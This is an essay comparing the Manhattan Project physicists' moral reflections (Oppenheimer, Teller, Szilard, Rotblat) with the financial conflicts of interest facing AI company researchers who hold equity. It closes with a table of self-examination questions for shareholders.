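In a 2008 essay, Berg wrote that most recombinant DNA researchers in the 1970s had worked in public institutions, so they could meet and speak freely. He thought this was no longer true, because many scientists now worked for companies that put commercial considerations first. He advised publicly funded scientists to work with the public on regulation as early as possible, warning that once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late".

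Berg knew both settings. He had led the pause as a professor, and his oral history, *A Stanford Professor's Career in Biochemistry, Science Politics, and the Biotechnology Industry* (Berg, 2000), also covers his work with the biotechnology company DNAX. But his memory of 1975 may be too rosy, because a public salary removed only one reason for silence. Henry Bourne, who wrote a history of gene cloning at UCSF, drew on complaints from Cohen and Boyer to suggest that some people at Asilomar were afraid to speak or vote freely because colleagues might disapprove of anyone who opposed caution. Cohen and Boyer had resented the restrictions, so their complaints should be discounted somewhat too.

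Scientists who held company shares could still support collective restraint. In 2019 Berg joined 17 other scientists and ethicists in calling for a worldwide moratorium on editing the genes of human eggs, sperm or embryos to produce children. Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier, who had each helped found a gene-editing company, also signed. But their companies were developing treatments that would not change the genes patients passed on to their children, so the moratorium would have cost their shareholders very little. When Berg signed the 1974 letter, by contrast, he agreed to give up experiments that researchers in his own laboratory wanted to do.

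## Which of the physicists' lessons do not carry over to AI researchers?

J. Robert Oppenheimer gave the two best-known accounts of how the atomic scientists judged themselves. The first was a speech to the Association of Los Alamos Scientists on 2 November 1945, shortly after he resigned as director, which the laboratory has published as *Farewell, Los Alamos* (1945). The second was a lecture at MIT in November 1947, printed as *Physics in the Contemporary World* (1948). Both audiences knew that the physicists had worked in secret, for a government at war, on a salary. AI researchers who look to Oppenheimer and his colleagues for comfort or guidance should first check whether the physicists' conclusions depended on those conditions.

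### Guilt without gain

In the lecture, Oppenheimer said that physicists felt a "peculiarly intimate responsibility" for atomic weapons because they had suggested and supported them, and had largely made them work. He thought radar had done more than the bomb to decide the war, but doubted that radar alone would have left physicists so troubled. He said that "the physicists have known sin" in "some sort of crude sense".

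People still disagree about what the sin was. Warnock (2023), in *What Did Oppenheimer Say After the First Atomic Test?*, quotes Oppenheimer as saying in 1961, "I carry no weight on my conscience," and mentions Freeman Dyson's suggestion that the sin was to have enjoyed the work. Edward Teller wrote about his conscience before the bomb existed, in a July 1945 letter explaining to Leo Szilard why he would do nothing about Szilard's petition (*Edward Teller’s Reply to Szilard’s Request*, 1945). He wrote that he had no hope of clearing his conscience, but that he had not worked on the project for "a very selfish reason" and had got more trouble than pleasure out of it.

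Both men could regret the bomb without having to answer the charge that they built it for money. An AI researcher with $10 million of shares also has to ask whether money was a motive. If the product does great harm, the researcher will have been paid for building it, and will have earned more the better it sold.

The difference in motives between the physicists and AI researchers is smaller than it looks, because the physicists' motives were mixed as well. The project advanced careers and kept young men out of combat, and Oppenheimer warned his Los Alamos audience that "what people say of their motives is not adequate". Large rewards also don't prove a bad motive, since many of Anthropic's early staff were worried about AI before they had any shares. But no physicist had an investment that rose in value as the weapon improved.

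The mathematician John von Neumann is said to have answered Oppenheimer's remark about sin by observing that people sometimes confess guilt to claim credit. In AI, that credit may be worth money, because confessing to having built something terrifyingly powerful could also impress investors. The responsibility that Oppenheimer described does apply to AI researchers, who also suggest, support and build the technology, but they can't assume that their service was disinterested.

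### Leaving the decision to governments

Oppenheimer said in 1961 that the use of scientists' work "is the problem of governments, not of scientists". President Truman held the same view. When Oppenheimer told him that he felt they had blood on their hands, Truman called him a cry-baby and later said, "He didn't drop the bomb, I did."

The Scientific Panel, whose four members included Oppenheimer, had taken a similar position before Hiroshima. In its *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), the panel wrote that scientists had "no proprietary rights" over the use of atomic energy and "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems it raised. Teller thought that happening to have developed this dreadful weapon should not give scientists a voice in its use, and that the responsibility belonged to the people as a whole, once they knew the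 facts.

This defence works only if somebody other than the scientists makes the decision. That was only partly true in 1945. The advisers who disclaimed special competence recommended direct military use in the same document, and the Interim Committee agreed on 21 June, according to OSTI. The public did not know that the bomb existed.

The defence is much weaker for AI researchers. Their companies decide what to build, whom to sell it to and when to release it; no elected official approved the launch of ChatGPT, for example. Many researchers also keep improving a product after its release.

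Researchers also influence the companies' political decisions. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California. OpenAI said its policy positions ultimately follow from what it sees in its own technology, and Curi's sources said executives were also responding to a public backlash.

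Part of the physicists' defence still holds. A junior engineer at OpenAI probably has no more say over a launch than a junior chemist at Oak Ridge had over Hiroshima. The advisers were also right that knowing how to build something dangerous does not entitle anyone to decide about it for everyone else. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) says private companies should not be able to put all of humanity in this much danger. In *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, Vendrov (2026) recalls that when he worked at Anthropic, its policy staff aimed to become the US government's most trusted adviser, which he regards as a bid for a share of the government's power. AI researchers have good reason to want elected leaders to make these decisions, but they can't claim that elected leaders have already made them.

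### Regret about secrecy

Oppenheimer told the Los Alamos scientists that secrecy "strikes at the very root of what science is", because a scientist has to believe in sharing knowledge with anyone who is interested. It had also affected his own judgement. He had advised on using the bomb while knowing, as he admitted in 1954, next to nothing about the military situation in Japan. His biographers Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin suggest that he might have changed his mind if he had known that Japan was close to surrendering on acceptable terms, according to Shortform's *J. Robert Oppenheimer on Japan*. (Historians still argue about how close it was.)

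The government withheld most of the facts that the physicists lacked, such as the early plans for targets and the state of the enemy. Few AI researchers can claim the same ignorance. They can use the model they are working on, see many of its test results and find out what customers do with it. They can publish some of their findings and read their rivals' papers. A researcher who says in ten years that they didn't know what the work was for will deserve less sympathy than Hans Bethe, who believed until Germany surrendered that it was the bomb's first target.

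AI companies keep secrets, including from one another, but nobody knows the answer to the biggest question, which is whether people can control an AI far more capable than themselves. More openness would therefore help AI researchers less than it would have helped Oppenheimer. It could also do harm, because a company that shared its most capable models with anyone interested would also give them to people who want to misuse them.

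AI researchers can find out more than the physicists could, so they can also choose to avoid finding out. If a researcher's shares have just doubled in value and she hears that another team has worrying test results, she has a reason not to ask to see them, and her colleagues would probably never notice that she hadn't asked.

### Waiting until the emergency ends

Many physicists meant to speak once the war was over. Oppenheimer said he would have liked to address his colleagues sooner but "couldn't talk to you as a director". Teller told Szilard that he felt entitled to work only for lifting the secrecy around the broad issues, which he understood would happen as soon as the military situation allowed.

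Szilard had no patience with waiting. In his covering letter for the petition, he pointed out that Germans who protested against the Nazis would have risked their lives or liberty, while scientists who protested against the bomb risked only the displeasure of the people in charge.

Waiting partly worked. The scientists' movement that began in the autumn of 1945 helped to win civilian control of atomic energy, but it came too late to affect the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Oppenheimer feared that the government had also missed its chance to make a clear statement of policy. He said in November that the natural time for one had been immediately after the first use of the bomb, and that "there may be tragedy in that loss".

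The physicists could expect the war to end and the public to be there to listen. AI researchers can't say when the race will end, and if their worst fears come true, nobody may be left to hear them. They also have less excuse for waiting to speak out, because they can already voice general alarm at fairly low risk.

Speaking late did give the physicists an advantage, because after Hiroshima nobody doubted that the bomb worked. AI researchers have to convince people of a danger that has not yet materialised, and some of the industry's leaders seem to have given up on doing so in time. Herbst (2026), in *The Clause That Can’t Fire*, relays reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for a public revolt after an AI catastrophe, which they thought would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. They reportedly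 believed that no regulation could pass beforehand, and wanted to shape the rules that politicians would consider afterwards. OpenAI said that its exercises covered a range of scenarios and treated none as inevitable.

This may be realistic if the first catastrophe is one that society can recover from. But the executives would help write rules that determine what their own companies are worth, whereas the physicists who lobbied Congress in 1945 owned no part of the atomic energy industry.

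An AI researcher may also put off speaking until their shares vest. Waiting for that and waiting for the race to calm down can lead to the same two years of silence, and the researcher may not be sure which is the real reason.

### Experts with nothing to sell

In June 1945 the four advisers claimed no special competence in politics, but on 17 August, 11 days after Hiroshima, their *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee* (1945) gave the secretary of war their opinions on the future of national security. The Franck Report had likewise said that its signers did not "presume to speak authoritatively" on national and international policy, and had then discussed both at length. The government soon made Oppenheimer a key adviser, as Physics Today's *Planning reactions to the Oppenheimer security-clearance review* (2026) notes.

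The physicists had authority because they understood the weapon and did not seem to profit from what they recommended. Time's *Science*, a 1948 article on the "known sin" lecture, reported Oppenheimer's hope that other people could learn from the scientist's way of life. Oppenheimer said a scientist learns early that he can be wrong and that it is futile to hide his mistakes. Readers might find this claim harder to accept from an AI researcher whose company is about to sell shares.

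AI researchers know their subject at least as well as the physicists knew theirs, but their company shares give people a reason to doubt them whatever they say. Sceptics suspect them of promoting their companies' products when they call AI dangerous, and critics suspect them of protecting their investment when they call it safe.

Outside experts may not be fully independent either. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that Anthropic employees will have a large influence on which AI safety work gets funded, because they will be major donors with a shared financial interest in the company. The post accepts that some of them may fund work that criticises Anthropic, and presents this as a prediction to be tested.

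The physicists were not perfectly disinterested. Oppenheimer admitted that they had an interest in playing up the bomb because they had made it and "our pride is involved". Their authority was also fragile. The historian Priscilla McMillan, quoted in FAS's *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer Hearing Declassified in Full*, judged that Oppenheimer's hearing undermined respect for independent scientific thinking when the country desperately needed it.

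AI researchers can earn trust in a way that few of the physicists could, by letting outsiders see their financial stake in what they say. When Daniel Kokotajlo put most of his family's wealth at risk to remain free to criticise OpenAI, outsiders could see what his opinion might cost him. Most researchers will not risk that much, but they could at least state what they own when they write or testify about AI, as medical journals ask doctors to.

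### What carries over

Interesting problems attract scientists even without a war or company shares. Teller told Szilard that he worked because the problems interested him, and that he would have felt it "a great restraint not to go ahead". He wrote that a sense of duty could have kept him out of such work, but could never have got him into it against his inclinations. Oppenheimer listed curiosity and a sense of adventure among his colleagues' motives, and approved of both. AI researchers could give the same reasons today, so paying them all in cash instead of shares would not remove the temptation to carry on.

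The race argument also carries over, and so does an objection Oppenheimer raised to a version of it. In his November speech he agreed that atomic weapons had been safest in American hands, but the government's "insistent note of unilateral responsibility" for them troubled him. He pointed out that there were 140 million Americans and two billion people on earth, and said Americans could not build an agreement by committing absolutely to their own views and denying everyone else's.

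Vendrov thinks Anthropic will generally do whatever increases its power, as long as it doesn't look like the bad guys, or at least looks no worse than Sam Altman. He adds that its staff want to look good to themselves, each other and the public, and have made serious sacrifices to do so. His account is harsh, and he left years ago, but it identifies a weakness in the race argument, which is that being better than a rival is much easier than being right.

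People at the AI firms, like those at Los Alamos, also take their cue from colleagues. Robert Wilson remembered that leaving was not in the air. Zarkesh writes that when intelligent, well-intentioned colleagues share your biases, "those biases become particularly hard to recognize". The mood at the AI firms is often anxious. Vendrov remembers a "fear-greed complex" that paralysed him at Anthropic, and says that by October 2026 it had spread across the San Francisco Bay Area, where everyone was worried and checking their phones. Frightened colleagues can reassure people as much as calm ones if they still come to work every morning, because they make it seem normal to fear the technology and keep building it.

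Teller at least consulted people who disagreed with him. He wrote to Szilard, invited him to show the letter to James Franck and Eugene Wigner, and asked all three "whether you think it is a crime to continue to work".

### "A nice house and car"

In August 2023 Michael Nielsen, a scientist who had worked on AI and, in the 1990s, on unrelated research at Los Alamos, spoke before a private screening of the film *Oppenheimer*. Many in the audience worked on AI. In the published version, *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'* (2023), he describes meeting a senior person from a well-known AI start-up at a party who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50%. When Nielsen asked why, in that case, they worked there, they replied that "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car".

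This is one anonymous remark at a party, and it may have been a joke or a way to end an awkward conversation. Someone that senior could probably have afforded a nice house in another job. Nielsen calls it an unusually stark version of a conversation he had had several times. People's reasons sometimes seemed to him sincerely thought out, but too often they seemed self-serving or self-deceiving. The nearest wartime equivalent would be a young physicist who admitted he stayed at Los Alamos because it kept him out of the infantry.

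Nielsen offered his audience four sketches of people on the Manhattan Project:

- **Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall** gave the secret of the bomb to the Soviet Union. Nielsen thinks that both were trying to do right and made a terrible error, which he takes as a warning that caring, courage and imagination are not enough.
- **Robert Wilson** joined on principle, out of fear of Germany, and later regretted staying after its defeat.
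- **Oppenheimer** had a genuine fear of the Nazis but also wanted success, and Nielsen suspects him of looking for excuses afterwards.
- **Joseph Rotblat** left, although he did not expect this to make any difference to the bomb.

Rotblat went on to help found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. Nielsen uses his example to argue against the idea that taking part in something must be all right if refusing would not stop it, since a choice that seems to have no effect may still lead to something later. The example proves less than Nielsen wants, because we remember Rotblat for what he did afterward, and most people who resign will not start an international movement. Still, an AI researcher can't know in advance that resigning will achieve nothing, just as Rotblat could not have known in 1944 that he would start such a movement.

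None of the sketches fits the person at the party, because none of these physicists was in it for the money.

### Questions for people who own shares

The physicists rarely had to ask how much money a change of mind would cost them. Szilard, with his patents, came closest. An AI researcher can work out a rough figure. In the earlier example, a researcher who had been at a company for 24 months had $2.4 million in unvested shares and $1.2 million in vested shares that they had not sold. Suppose this researcher decides that the company should stop building new models, resigns, and argues the case so persuasively that the share price halves. They lose the $2.4 million and half of the $1.2 million, or $3 million in all. The prospect of that loss is a good reason for them to examine their present opinion carefully, though it doesn't show that the opinion is wrong.

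| Question | One way to check |
|---|---|
| Would I hold the same view after selling my shares? | Write the view down before a sale and read it again some months later |
| What would it cost me to change my mind? | Add the unvested shares to the likely fall in the value of the rest |
| Would I accept this argument from a rival's employee? | Read it with the companies' names swapped |
| Am I waiting for the right moment or for a vesting date? | Compare the date when I plan to speak with my share schedule |
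| Who has told me that I am wrong? | Ask informed people who own no AI shares |

It is hard for researchers to answer the question about selling by imagining a sale, because a bias can outlast the role that caused it, as it did in Engel and Glöckner's courtroom experiment. An actual sale is a better test, though most Anthropic staff cannot sell everything until well into 2027. An opinion that stays the same after a sale is only weak evidence that the money never mattered, because owning the shares may have had a lasting effect. If the opinion changes within weeks of the sale, the researcher should wonder whether the shares had influenced it in the years before.

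When Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he planned to accept equity for the time being, while keeping his spending and commitments low enough that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value. He would consider giving up the shares later, for example if his role or influence changed. In a reply to a reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that he did not turn down that much money lightly, partly because he could donate it and partly because he valued security and might want to help his family. He added that refusing equity would not remove every bias, because an employee might still not want to risk a salary or annoy people.

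Carlsmith also raised the possibility of paying safety staff entirely in cash, at a level comparable to other researchers' total pay. This would give them less reason to protect the share price. He thought that if they gave up their equity and got nothing in return, safety jobs would become less attractive to strong researchers who also care about money.

Whatever questions researchers ask themselves, they should write down their answers at the time. Wellerstein's *Martian Perspectives* (2012) recounts that Teller, later in life, occasionally argued that he had opposed the bombing of Hiroshima. But a month before the bombing, he had written to Szilard that "actual combat use might even be the best thing" to convince everybody that the next war would be fatal.
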